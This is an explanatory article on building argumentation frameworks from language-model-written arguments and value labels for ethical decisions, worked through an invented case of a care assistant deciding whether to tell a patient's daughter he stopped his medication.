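# Ethical decisions from arguments written by language models and judged by formal semantics

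## What an argumentation framework is, and the case used throughout

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a graph. The nodes are arguments, the arrows show which arguments attack or support which, and a fixed mathematical rule determines which arguments are accepted. Researchers call the graph an argumentation framework and the rule a semantics. People built these graphs by hand for about thirty years, but more recently several groups have used large language models to build them. The model writes arguments for and against a claim or proposed action, states which attack or support which, and usually assigns each a value or score. The semantics then computes the verdict from the graph.

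The attraction is that anyone who has the graph can check the last step by rerunning the rule, which will give the same answer. This matters for decisions that somebody may have to justify afterwards, including ethical ones. But a model supplied everything in the graph, and usually nobody has verified it. The main question about these systems is how useful a correct calculation is with such inputs.

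### Why anyone joins the two

Argumentation frameworks used to take a lot of work to build. In *Value-based Argumentation*, a survey chapter, Atkinson and Bench-Capon reprint one that researchers in AI and law built for seven court cases about the ownership of hunted or straying animals, including a fox, a whale and a parrot. It has about two dozen arguments. For each one, somebody had to write the text, decide which other arguments it attacks and, in most cases, say which purpose of the law it serves, such as clear rules or useful economic activity. The result was a model of wild-animal law, and extending it to a dispute over a record-breaking baseball took another paper. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) write that this dependence on hand-crafted knowledge bases and domain-specific rules has often held the field back in practice.

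A language model can write a passable argument on almost any subject, and it can also produce a decision. But *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) points out that even when a model writes out its reasoning step by step, nothing guarantees that the steps follow from each other or that the answer follows from the steps. A user who disagrees can say so in another prompt, but with no assurance that the objection will have the intended effect.

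People worried about opaque decisions before language models existed. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a black-box algorithm to identify likely fraudsters. The algorithm was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities made the families it flagged repay their benefits. Prajescu and Confalonieri think argumentation suits the law because legal conclusions can be defeated by new considerations, can be challenged, and are sensitive to values. Ethical conclusions have the same three features.

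Freedman and colleagues built ArgLLM, a system that uses a language model's fluency to write arguments but leaves the final decision to a formal semantics. One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Direct prompting and step-by-step prompting both gave the answer "false". In ArgLLM, the model wrote one argument for the claim (the works were once controversial), which it scored 0.85, and one against it (precise historical records are lacking), which it scored 0.70. The semantics combined these scores into a strength of 0.75 for the claim, and the system returned "true". A reader can see exactly how the scores led to "true", but the model's reasons for choosing them are as obscure as its reasons for the direct answer.

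Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a medical example. A framework recommends that a doctor prescribe a drug because the symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician then adds an argument that the patient has a contraindication. Applying the semantics to the whole graph again may reverse the recommendation, without the physician having to persuade the model.

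### The case

The following case was made up for this reference. A software assistant helps care for a man who lives at home. It learns that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure drugs. He is competent to make his own medical decisions, and he doesn't want his daughter to know. Should the assistant tell her?

| Label | Argument | Value | Base score | With supports and scores | With values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
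| R | The assistant should tell the daughter. | none | 0.5 | the root | absent |
| H | Her knowing protects him. | health | 0.8 | supports R | attacks C |
| C | He asked for silence. | autonomy | 0.7 | attacks R | attacks H |
| E | Telling his doctor protects him without telling her. | health | 0.5 | attacks H | attacks H |

The last two columns differ because the two main kinds of framework differ. One kind has a root, which is a claim or proposed action at the top of the graph, and allows both supports and attacks. The other allows only attacks, so R is left out, H stands for telling the daughter, C stands for silence, and H and C attack each other. The scores are stipulated, and are the kind a language model returns when prompted to rate an argument's strength.

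In Scientific American, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson described a robot that had to make a similar choice. They had given it an ethical principle for deciding how often to remind a patient to take a medication.

### Dung's framework and the grounded extension

Nearly everything in the field goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It defines an argumentation framework as a pair $(Ar, att)$, where $Ar$ is a set of arguments and $att$ is the set of ordered pairs $(a, b)$ such that $a$ attacks $b$. An argument is an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments, so its wording does not affect the calculation.

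A set of arguments $S$ defends an argument $a$ if, for every argument that attacks $a$, some member of $S$ attacks that attacker. (An argument without attackers needs no defence, so every set defends it, even the empty one.) Write $F(S)$ for the collection of all arguments that $S$ defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that $F$ maps to itself, and in a finite framework a simple procedure finds it:

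$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = F(E_k), \qquad \text{stop when } E_{k+1} = E_k.$$

The grounded extension contains the arguments that nothing attacks, the arguments those defend, and so on until there are no more to add. Each framework has exactly one grounded extension, and no two arguments in the extension attack each other.

Take H, C and E with the attacks H→C, C→H and E→H, and leave values and scores aside for now.

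- Nothing attacks E, so $E_1 = \{E\}$.
- The only attacker of C is H, and E attacks H. So E defends C, and $E_2 = \{E, C\}$.
- H would need a defender against E, and there is none. $E_3 = E_2$, and the procedure stops.

The grounded extension is {C, E}, and the assistant keeps quiet. Dung took his guiding idea from an old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best, and his first example has the same structure as this case. Two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other's government does not recognise hers. The second replies that hers does not recognise his either. The first adds that his is a terrorist government. The first two arguments attack each other and the third attacks the second, so the rule accepts the first and third arguments.

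If E is missing, H and C attack each other and there are no other attacks. $F(\emptyset)$ is then empty, so the procedure stops at once and the grounded extension is empty. Dung illustrates this deadlock with Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, but presumably not one because he was a Republican. A sceptical reasoner accepts neither conclusion. Dung also defines a more permissive semantics, the preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that are free of internal attacks and defend all their members. The preferred extensions here are {H} and {C}, and nothing in the graph favours one over the other.

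The rule therefore always gives exactly one answer, possibly an empty set, and that answer depends only on the arrows. If the sentence behind E were false or gibberish, the output would still be {C, E}. Ignoring content does little harm when lawyers have spent months on the framework, since they are responsible for what the sentences say, but it is a serious limitation when a model writes the sentences.

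### Values and audiences

Deadlocks like the one between H and C are common in ethics, and more information often doesn't resolve them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain this with the philosopher John Searle's idea of direction of fit. Beliefs about the present and the past have to fit the one actual world, so a factual dispute has a right answer that full information would reveal. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their desires, and even perfectly rational people with perfect information may disagree because they rank their values differently.

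The distinction also matters for the experiments with language models. Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on claims drawn from question sets that come with answer keys, such as TruthfulQA and the medical collection MedQA. The case of the man and his daughter has no answer key. A high score on factual claims shows that the model's arguments and numbers track the truth fairly well in those domains, but we can't securely infer that they would also track what matters morally.

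In 2002 Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool, added values to Dung's framework. His motivating example, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, is a dispute over income tax. One person wants to raise it because that promotes equality, and the other objects that society should reward enterprise. The arguments conflict, yet neither side will withdraw, and each may grant that the other has a point. An attack can therefore be genuine and still fail if the listener cares more about the value the attacked argument promotes.

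A value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, adds three things to Dung's pair. In the formulation of Atkinson and Bench-Capon it is a quintuple $(Ar, att, V, val, P)$, where $V$ is a set of values, $val$ assigns one value to each argument, and $P$ is a set of audiences. An audience is an ordering of the values, and it stands for a person or group who ranks them that way. The condition for a successful attack, which Bench-Capon calls a defeat, is exact:

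> $a$ defeats $b$ for an audience if and only if $a$ attacks $b$ and the audience does not prefer $val(b)$ to $val(a)$.

An attack fails for an audience only if that audience strictly prefers the target's value to the attacker's, so it succeeds when the two arguments share a value or the audience has no ranking between their values. Factual arguments usually carry the value "truth", which every audience must rank first so that nobody can dismiss a fact by preferring another value. Removing the attacks that fail for an audience turns the VAF into an ordinary Dung framework, which can then be evaluated to find what that audience accepts. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one set of accepted arguments, which is never empty and is the same under the grounded and preferred semantics.

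With only H and C, this breaks the deadlock. An audience that ranks health above autonomy blocks C's attack on H, while H's attack on C succeeds, so the result is {H} and the assistant tells the daughter. An audience that ranks autonomy first gets {C}. When E is added back, no audience can block its attack on H, because both arguments carry the value health. Both audiences therefore accept E, which defeats H and leaves nothing to defeat C. They both reach {C, E} and keep the man's secret. Even a person who puts health above everything has no reason to tell the daughter if telling the doctor will protect the man.

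Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, as with C and E here. An argument is subjectively acceptable if only some audiences accept it, and indefensible if none does, as with H. "Objectively" is a strong word for acceptance under every ordering of the values in one particular graph, since adding a single argument to the graph can remove that status.

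Bench-Capon's own moral example shows how easily removing one argument can change the outcome. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. Bench-Capon wrote six arguments about the case by hand and gave each the value life or property. The argument that Hal must compensate Carla survives whichever value ranks first, but only because another argument says that he endangered her life by using insulin she might need. If Carla were a pharmacist and not a diabetic, that other argument would disappear, and whether Hal owed her anything would depend on how the audience ranks life against property. Argument E has a similar role in the case of the daughter, where it determines whether the ranking of values matters. In the newer systems, whether an argument like E gets written and which value label it carries may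 depend on a language model.

### Scores in place of acceptance

Most systems that use language models give each argument a numerical strength rather than a plain yes or no, using a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, define it as a quadruple $(X, R^-, R^+, \tau)$ consisting of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function $\tau$ that gives each argument a base score. "Bipolar" means that the framework has supports as well as attacks. The base score, which lies between 0 and 1 in the systems discussed here, is an argument's strength before considering its attackers and supporters. A semantics for a QBAF, usually called a gradual semantics, computes each argument's final strength $\sigma$, which takes them into account.

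Baroni and colleagues show that Dung's frameworks are a special case with no supports and every base score at the top of the scale. They also collected the properties that researchers had required of gradual semantics. One is that an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. Another, which they call balance, is that an argument's final strength can differ from its base score only if its attackers and supporters are unequal in strength. Different formulas satisfy these properties but produce different final strengths.

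As a QBAF, the case is a small tree. H supports R, C attacks R, and E attacks H. No argument attacks or supports C or E, so their final strengths equal their base scores, 0.7 and 0.5. H has a base score of 0.8, which E's attack reduces. R is a neutral root with a base score of 0.5, so the assistant starts with no leaning either way, and only the other arguments change R's strength. If R ends above 0.5, the verdict is to tell the daughter. H has a higher base score than C, so the verdict depends on how much E weakens H, which in turn depends on the formula.

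The meaning of the base scores is less clear. In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025), the starting strength of an argument stands for "initial credence in, or importance of," the argument. These two readings differ little for a factual claim but sharply for C. Nobody doubts that the man asked for silence, so as a credence the score should be close to 1. The 0.7 makes sense only as a judgment of how much his request should weigh. E's score mixes the two readings, since whether a call to the doctor would protect him is partly a factual question. A model asked for its "confidence" in each argument could answer in either sense, or in one sense for C and the other for E, and the semantics would combine the numbers regardless.

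### The stages of the pipeline

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the existing systems into four stages. In the first, construction, a model writes the arguments and the relations between them, or draws them from documents. In the second, a model, a fixed setting or an explicit priority rule supplies the scores or preferences. In the third, the semantics computes acceptance or final strengths, and in the fourth, a decision step turns these into a verdict. ArgLLM uses a threshold of 0.5 for the decision step, but in some other systems a language model sees the accepted arguments and makes the final judgment, so the formal result is only advisory. Some systems also let a person intervene afterwards. For example, users of the tool described in *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) can change a base score or add their own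 attacking or supporting arguments.

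## How a language model is made to write the arguments and attacks

A program builds a graph like the one in the case by sending a language model a series of short requests and combining the answers. The wording and order of the requests limit which arguments can appear and which arrows can connect them.

### One supporter and one attacker

ArgLLM has the simplest procedure. Its prompt asks for a single short argument supporting a given claim, and a second copy of the prompt, with "supporting" changed to "attacking", asks for one against it. The argument has to concern whether the claim is true. The model may answer N/A if it has no valid and convincing argument, but the prompt sets a low bar by adding that this means a non-zero probability that the claim is true. Almost any claim passes that test. (The attacking version contains the same words, where they make little sense.)

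These two arguments and the root make a graph of depth 1, with three nodes. For depth 2, the program sends the same pair of requests about each of the two new arguments. If every request yields an argument, the graph has seven nodes. The graph is always a tree in which each argument below the root points at exactly one other, so no argument can attack two others and no two arguments can attack each other.

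When the program prompts the model for an attack, it draws an attack arrow from whatever the model returns, without having the model classify the text as a support or an attack. This avoids a step that could go wrong, but the procedure has no check that the model wrote an attack.

The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. Freedman and colleagues wrote three candidate prompts and tested them with two models on 400 claims. Performance varied widely, and they kept the prompts with the best average. They could measure performance because they knew which claims were true. For an ethical decision, a developer would have to choose between prompts by judging which arguments look better.

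### A prompt for the case

The ArgLLM prompt doesn't quite fit the question of whether the assistant should tell the daughter, since the root is now an action and not a factual claim. An adapted version might read:

> Case: A man who lives at home has stopped taking his blood-pressure drugs. He is competent to make his own medical decisions and does not want his daughter to know. A software assistant that helps care for him has found out.
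>
> Proposed action: The assistant should tell the daughter.
>
> Statement under discussion: [the action, or an argument already written]
>
> Write one short argument that [supports / attacks] this statement and bears on whether the assistant should take the action. Use only the facts given. If there is no sound argument of this kind, answer N/A.

The program would send this six times with different text in the brackets. The answers below are invented, but a model could plausibly write them.

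| Depth | Request | Possible answer | Label in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | support R | Her knowing protects him. | H |
| 1 | attack R | He asked for silence. | C |
| 2 | support H | She could watch for warning signs. | none |
| 2 | attack H | Telling his doctor protects him without telling her. | E |
| 2 | support C | He is competent to decide. | none |
| 2 | attack C | A promise of silence can lapse when a life is at risk. | none |

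At depth 1 the model can produce H and C. It can't produce E as an attack on H, because the program doesn't request attacks on H until depth 2. It could offer E as its one attack on R ("tell his doctor instead"), but then C would be missing. At depth 2 the model can attack H with E, but it gets only one attack on H and might instead write that the daughter can't make him take his tablets. The four-node tree from the previous section would result only if the model wrote H, C and E and answered N/A to the other three requests.

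The adapted prompt repeats the case and the proposed action every time, while the published ArgLLM prompt has only a slot for the text under discussion. E probably depends on this repetition. A model given only "Her knowing protects him" and asked to attack it would most likely deny it. E instead describes another way to get the same protection, which is an objection only if someone has proposed telling her.

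The value-based version of the case also needs H and C to attack each other, which this procedure can't produce. A developer would have to add the mutual attack by a fixed rule or have the model judge every ordered pair of arguments. There are six such pairs for three arguments and thirty for the six arguments in the table.

### Other ways of building the graph

ArgLLM relies only on what the model learned in training. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method is sensitive to noisy or contradictory evidence, and uses a QBAF instead of the model to weigh the passages. It takes a claim and the retrieved passages and produces a graph showing which passages support or attack the claim. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented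 Generation* (2026) points out that ArgRAG treats each retrieved chunk of a document as a single argument and doesn't look for separate arguments inside it.

This gives the reader a source to check. But a passage from a code of professional conduct might state both a duty of confidentiality and an exception for serious danger, and a single arrow from it to R would be wrong about one of them. A search of published documents also wouldn't find C, because the man's request for silence is a fact about him.

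*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several models write the arguments. The input is again a claim. Each of three small models writes up to three short arguments about the claim, then up to three about each of those. The model determines how many to write and whether each one supports or attacks. At depth 2, the three trees can contain 36 arguments in total below the root. The program then merges the trees into one, either keeping every argument or combining arguments from different trees whose texts are similar enough by a numerical measure. A fourth model scores the result.

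In the case, this removes the limit of a single slot, so one model could write both C and E as attacks on R at depth 1. E would then count directly against telling the daughter instead of weakening H. This changes the graph and may change the final strength.

#### Argument schemes and critical questions

None of these methods tells the model what kind of objection to look for. Philosophers of argument have long catalogued common patterns of reasoning, which they call argument schemes. A scheme has premises, a conclusion and variables to fill in, and it comes with critical questions that a good argument of that pattern should survive. Hong, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *ArgMed-Agents*, use schemes for clinical decisions. The main one runs: given patient fact F, and in order to achieve goal G, decision D promotes G, so D should be considered. It has four critical questions:

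1. Is there evidence that D promotes G?
2. Does D have side effects for the patient?
3. Can D achieve G?
4. Is there another decision that achieves G?

ArgMed-Agents takes a clinical question and produces a Dung framework whose only relation is attack. Each argument is one filled-in scheme or one objection. A model acting as generator proposes a decision, and a second, the verifier, checks it against the critical questions. If the decision fails a question, the verifier sends back the reason, the generator writes a new argument from it, and the program records that argument as an attack on the old one. In one example, a young woman with a tremor needs a drug to prevent headaches. The generator proposes valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. Two further arguments then attack the choice of valproic acid, one about its side effects in general and one about her tremor, so the solver leaves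 the other two drugs as options.

The scheme fits H well. F is that the man has stopped taking his drugs, G is protecting him, and D is telling the daughter. The second question could lead to C if "side effects" includes breaching his confidence, and the fourth is almost a direct request for E. A developer who wanted arguments like E would be more likely to get them by asking the fourth question than by requesting an attack without guidance.

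ArgMed-Agents also has fixed rules for attacks. Arguments for different decisions all attack each other, and an argument for a decision may not attack an argument for a belief. If the program classifies E as a belief ("there is another way to protect him"), E defeats H and nothing can attack E, so silence wins as before. If it classifies E as a rival decision ("tell the doctor"), then H, C and E all attack each other. ArgMed-Agents would list all three as options, and the grounded extension would be empty. The results differ even though the wording of E is nearly the same in both versions. The rule that decisions exclude one another also suits this case less well than a choice between drugs, because the assistant can tell the doctor and say nothing to the daughter.

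#### Rules and preferences

A system can also have the model extract rules from a text and leave a solver to build the arguments. LLM-ASPIC+ does this by extracting rules and preferences for ASPIC+, an established formalism in which an argument is a chain of rules leading from premises to a conclusion. The chain shows more of an argument's structure than a node containing a sentence, but the model has to extract every rule correctly and also identify which rules override others.

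Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, measured how often that goes wrong in a similar system. The system translates a written policy into conditional sentences in restricted English, such as "IF ... THEN ALWAYS ...", which a second program turns into arguments. The form of a sentence fixes its strength, so a rule with ALWAYS beats one without. Koumi and Kakas had language models write 550 policies and another model, o3-mini, translate them. They then checked the translations by hand, and 203 of them (37%) needed correction. o3-mini handled exceptions relatively well, but it often missed the strength of a rule when the policy only implied it. For policies that combined ordinary rules with strong ones, 91% of the translations needed correction.

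Ethical guidance often leaves its priorities implicit in this way. A care home's policy might require staff to respect residents' wishes about their families and, three paragraphs later, to act to prevent serious harm. A translator has to decide which requirement is stronger, and the case of the man and his daughter depends mostly on that decision.

#### A panel of experts

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, organise the writing as a discussion. The input is any topic. One model, the Orchestrator, turns it into a single task, lists the factors to consider and gives each of the other models a field of expertise. These experts first answer independently, because Jin and colleagues want to avoid early agreement. Each distinct answer becomes the root of its own tree, and the discussion then adds up to three levels:

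- Every expert agrees or disagrees with each answer and gives reasons.
- Experts review the reasons that others wrote.
- The author of a reason replies to attacks on it. These replies can only be attacks.

The output is one QBAF per answer, and each unit in it is one expert's reason, review or reply. In the case, the experts might answer "tell her", "keep quiet" and "tell his doctor". E would then be a proposal with arguments for and against it, which seems more natural than placing it under H.

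Models tend to repeat each other, and Jin and colleagues found that near-duplicates push strengths towards 0 or 1. ARGORA therefore filters new arguments by similarity. It keeps a candidate $a$ only if

$$\max_{p}\ \cos\big(\phi(a), \phi(p)\big) \le \rho,$$

where $p$ runs over the statements one level up, $\phi$ turns a text into a vector, and $\rho$ is a threshold. A second check compares it with other arguments under the same parent. If the first check rejects every candidate, the program keeps the least similar one. One worry is that a blunt contradiction shares most of its words with the sentence it contradicts, so the filter might discard it as a repetition. Similarity of this kind is in any case a rough guide to meaning. In the policy experiment, the share of translations that needed correction was about the same, 35% to 40%, whether a translation scored high or low for similarity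 to the original.

The systems also differ in how they settle whether an arrow is an attack or a support:

| System | Unit of argument | What settles attack or support |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | one short generated argument | the request that the program sent |
| ArgRAG | one retrieved chunk of text | a judgment about the chunk and the claim |
| MArgE | one short generated argument | the model that wrote it |
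| ArgMed-Agents | a filled-in scheme or an objection | a failed critical question, plus fixed rules |
| LLM-ASPIC+, LLM-COGNICA | a rule or chain of rules | conflicting conclusions and relative strength |
| ARGORA | an expert's reason, review or reply | the expert's stated agreement or disagreement |

### Errors in the graph

Some attacks don't address the claim they target. In the Kepler example, the lack of precise historical records is a reason for doubt, but not evidence that Spain never banned the books. In another of Freedman and colleagues' examples, an attack with a score of 0.9 relied on fallacious reasoning and led ArgLLM to reject a true claim. The verdict changed only after a user noticed the fallacy and lowered the score to 0.5. In the case, a model asked to attack H might write that the man values his independence. This is a fair objection to telling the daughter, but not to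 H, the statement that her knowing would protect him. It belongs under R, where it would largely repeat C.

An arrow can also be recorded as an attack when it should be a support, or the reverse. A model asked for an attack on C might write that the man is competent to make his own decisions, which supports C. ArgLLM would still record an attack, because that is what the model was asked to write. In ARGORA, if an expert agrees with an answer but includes a reservation among the reasons, the program records the reservation as a support.

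A subtler problem is that an argument can depend on a hidden premise. "Her knowing protects him" is a reason to tell her only if nothing less intrusive would do. E attacks that assumption without disputing the sentence itself. Argumentation theorists call this an undercut, an attack on the step from a reason to a conclusion, whereas a rebuttal attacks a statement directly. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of arguing that it rained because the lawn is wet. The reply that a sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but denies that this shows it rained. The paper's system puts an extra node on the arrow from reason to conclusion so that an undercut can target that step.

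A plain QBAF has no such node, so in this case E had to be drawn as an attack on H. This simplification is reasonable, but a model used to check whether E refutes "Her knowing protects him" could justifiably return "no" and delete the arrow that the verdict depends on. Writing H out in full ("her knowing protects him, and nothing less intrusive would") solves the problem, because E then contradicts it directly.

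Finally, the model can make things up. It might support H by adding that the daughter is a nurse, and this argument would count as much as a true one with the same score and position. Ng and colleagues rely on their separate scoring model to catch inventions, and in one example it scored two such arguments at 0.05. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to its source text so that a person can check it. That works for facts about the man, which the prompt lists, but less well for moral considerations, which may be just as good without a source.

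A rule can also introduce an invented fact. Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* shows rules that a model wrote for diagnosing joint disease. One infers asymmetric joint inflammation from the absence of symmetric inflammation, and another infers gout from asymmetric inflammation and high uric acid. If "not" means "not known to be", as is usual in logic programs, a solver that applies these rules correctly would conclude that a patient with high uric acid and healthy joints has gout.

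Hong and colleagues suggest that some errors can be detected from the graph alone. They conjecture that the model's reasoning contains an error exactly when ArgMed-Agents rejects every proposed decision. They found identifiable reasoning errors in 63% of the cases of this kind that they examined. Rejection of every decision is therefore a useful warning sign, but more than a third of those cases remain unexplained, and the result doesn't show that graphs which do yield a decision are sound. I expect the sign to be less reliable in ethics. Telling the daughter betrays the man's confidence, and keeping quiet leaves him at risk. If neither objection is answered, ArgMed-Agents rejects both options, even though the model may have described a real dilemma correctly.

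### How well models recognise arguments and relations

The closest measurements come from argument mining, the task of finding arguments in existing text. Pirozelli and colleagues built a mining pipeline and ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The pipeline picks out the relevant statements, identifies the main conclusion, finds the statements that support or attack it, and then does the same for each of those statements. Optional steps add hidden premises and undercuts.

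In a test on 42 short arguments from a textbook, on everyday and philosophical topics, the pipeline found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 80.57% of the links between statements right. The second figure covers only arguments in which the pipeline had already found at least two of the right statements, and it measures whether a link exists, not whether it is a support or an attack. Annotators rated the pipeline's handling of undercuts 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained any. The graphs varied considerably from run to run, so a single graph may not be representative.

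Scores were much lower on two larger collections. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Collection | Relations, whole pipeline | Relations, correct statements supplied | Earlier trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 19.33 | 46.21 | 38.71 |
| Student essays | 0.34 | 22.67 | 55.17 |

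Strict marking accounts for much of the gap between the first two columns. A statement counted only if its boundaries matched the human annotation exactly, and when a statement failed, its relations failed too. In the middle column, the pipeline's medical score is higher than the earlier system's, but the pipeline was given the statements, while the earlier system had to find them. Even with the correct statements, the pipeline's relations were far from reliable, especially in the longer essays. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

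These scores don't apply directly to ArgLLM or MArgE, which don't extract passages from a text. They apply more closely to systems that extract arguments or rules from documents. Writing an attack on request is easier than recognising one in someone else's prose, so I'd guess that a model writing attacks gets the sign right more often than these figures suggest. For moral arguments, the closest test is the textbook's philosophical examples, and there are very few of them.

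Errors do more harm when subtasks are chained. Vasileiou and colleagues cite experiments on preparing argumentative essays in which language models did well on single subtasks but got worse when one subtask fed the next. In a tree, a wrong arrow can also switch an argument's side, because that side depends on every arrow between the argument and the root. An argument counts in favour of the root if the path from it to the root contains an even number of attacks, and against the root if the number is odd. E attacks H and H supports R, so E counts against telling the daughter. If the program wrongly drew H as an attack on R, H and everything beneath it would change sides, and E would count in favour of telling her.

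Suppose, for illustration, that each arrow has the right sign with probability 0.8, independently of the others. An argument at depth 1 is then on the right side 80% of the time. An argument at depth 2 is on the right side if the two arrows above it are both right or both wrong, which has probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The chance that all six arrows in a seven-node tree are right is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. Going to depth 2 includes E in the graph, but E's side then depends on the signs of two arrows.

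## How arguments get their value labels and values get their order

Besides the arguments and arrows, a value-based framework needs a value for each argument and a ranking of the values. These let the semantics take account of what somebody cares about. In the table for the case of the man and his daughter, H and E promote health and C promotes autonomy by stipulation. In a working system, a language model would probably assign the labels and might supply the ranking too.

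### What exists so far

No published system seems to have a language model write the arguments, label each one with a value and pass the result to a value-based semantics, but some work covers parts of this process. Value Lens, a tool by de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025), covers roughly the labelling step only. It uses a language model to detect values in text and aims to tell whether an action promotes or undermines them.

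In *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, a designer builds a formal model by listing the options, the observable features each option affects, and the values those features influence. An argument consists of an option, a feature and the chain of values the feature leads to, so its label comes from the model and nobody has to infer it from a sentence. The running example is a garden sprinkler. By default, keeping the garden watered outranks saving water, so the sprinkler runs. When it rains, a more specific context removes that ranking and records that the garden gets watered anyway. Leaving the sprinkler off then satisfies both values, and CAVA recommends it.

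The case fits this scheme well. Suppose the options are to tell the daughter, tell the doctor or tell nobody. One feature is whether anyone can step in, which influences health, and another is whether the daughter knows, which influences autonomy. Telling the doctor does as well as any option on both features, so CAVA would recommend it without having to rank health and autonomy. But a person has to think of telling the doctor and enter the options and features by hand. No language model takes part, and a software implementation is left to future work.

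The gap partly reflects how the field divided its work. Researchers have studied what to do with labelled arguments much more than where the labels come from. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 papers on systems that represent values explicitly or build them into formal rules. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already settled the values.

### How well models identify values

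A labeller first needs a list of values, and many researchers use the ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Autonomy is close to self-direction, but health isn't on the list. H ("her knowing protects him") could come under security, which includes safety, or under benevolence, which includes care for people close to us. McKinlay and colleagues give the similar example of family loyalty, which could count as tradition or as security.

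Early work, including the 2023 ValueEval competition, assigned value labels to texts in isolation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, needed labels for whole debates, so they built a labeller and compared it with human annotations. The labeller receives the argument, its topic and side, definitions of the ten values and, where available, similar human-labelled examples. It scores every value several times and averages the results. They also tried asking GPT-4o directly.

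Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, used GPT-4o to label arguments with values from a list of 301, and checked 200 of the labelled arguments. In the table, precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, recall is the share of correct labels that the model found, and F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

| Labeller | Values to choose from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
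| GPT-4o asked directly (Li and colleagues) | 10 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Purpose-built labeller (Li and colleagues) | 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o (Nair and Wang) | 301 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o did better with 301 values than with ten, probably because the arguments were easier to label and the check was more lenient. Nair and Wang's prompts encouraged the model to appeal to values, and many of the resulting arguments name the value outright. One begins "Honesty and authenticity", and GPT-4o labelled it with those two values. For the check, a person judged whether the labels already assigned were relevant, and the recall figure relies on a list of candidates that GPT-5 suggested. H, C and E don't name their values, so I expect results closer to the ten-value figures. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

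All these scores are for sets of labels, whereas Bench-Capon's framework allows one value per argument. Someone has to choose which label to keep, and this may be harder for model-written arguments. Li and colleagues took 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates and compared one human debate on each with debates generated by GPT-5.4, three other general models and a specialised debating system. The human debates appealed to an average of 4.9 of the ten values, and the generated debates to an average of between 5.4 and 5.6.

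The difference was larger within single speeches. Li and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is zero when a speech appeals to only one value and rises as it appeals more evenly to several. The average was 1.25 for people and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems, and the gap remained after they controlled for length and other surface features. In a blind test with 120 university debaters, the judges rated GPT-5.4's values as slightly clearer than the human speakers' values, but they picked the human debate as the more focused in 74% of comparisons that included one. A speech contains several arguments, so a single short argument from ArgLLM may well be more focused than a speech. Still, a model asked to defend telling the doctor could easily mention the man's safety, his privacy and his trust in the assistant in one sentence.

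*Preference-based argumentation: arguments supporting multiple values* generalises Bench-Capon's framework so that one argument can promote several values. This avoids an arbitrary choice of label but requires a rule for comparing sets of values. Suppose E attacks H, E promotes both health and autonomy, H promotes only health, and the audience ranks health first. The attack succeeds if the rule compares the best value on each side, but fails if it compares the worst.

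The number of value labels also affects which attacks succeed. *Growth First, Care Second? (2026)* extracted 2,288 distinct values from everyday dilemmas and grouped them into 175, then 33, then four. A very fine list might label H "safety" and E "medical care", and E's attack would then fail for an audience that preferred safety. With only the four broadest groups, H, C and E might all come under "Security & Stability", and no attack among them could fail, however the audience ranked the values.

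A developer can make labelling easier by asking the model to name the value as it writes the argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect arguments to values through argument schemes. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) quotes one such scheme: in circumstances S, action A will achieve goal G and so promote value V. For E, the action is telling the doctor, the goal is that someone competent watches over him, and the value is health. The scheme gives a reason for the label, and a critical question can challenge the label. The model can still fill in V wrongly, but a reader can compare it with the goal.

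### What one wrong label does to the case

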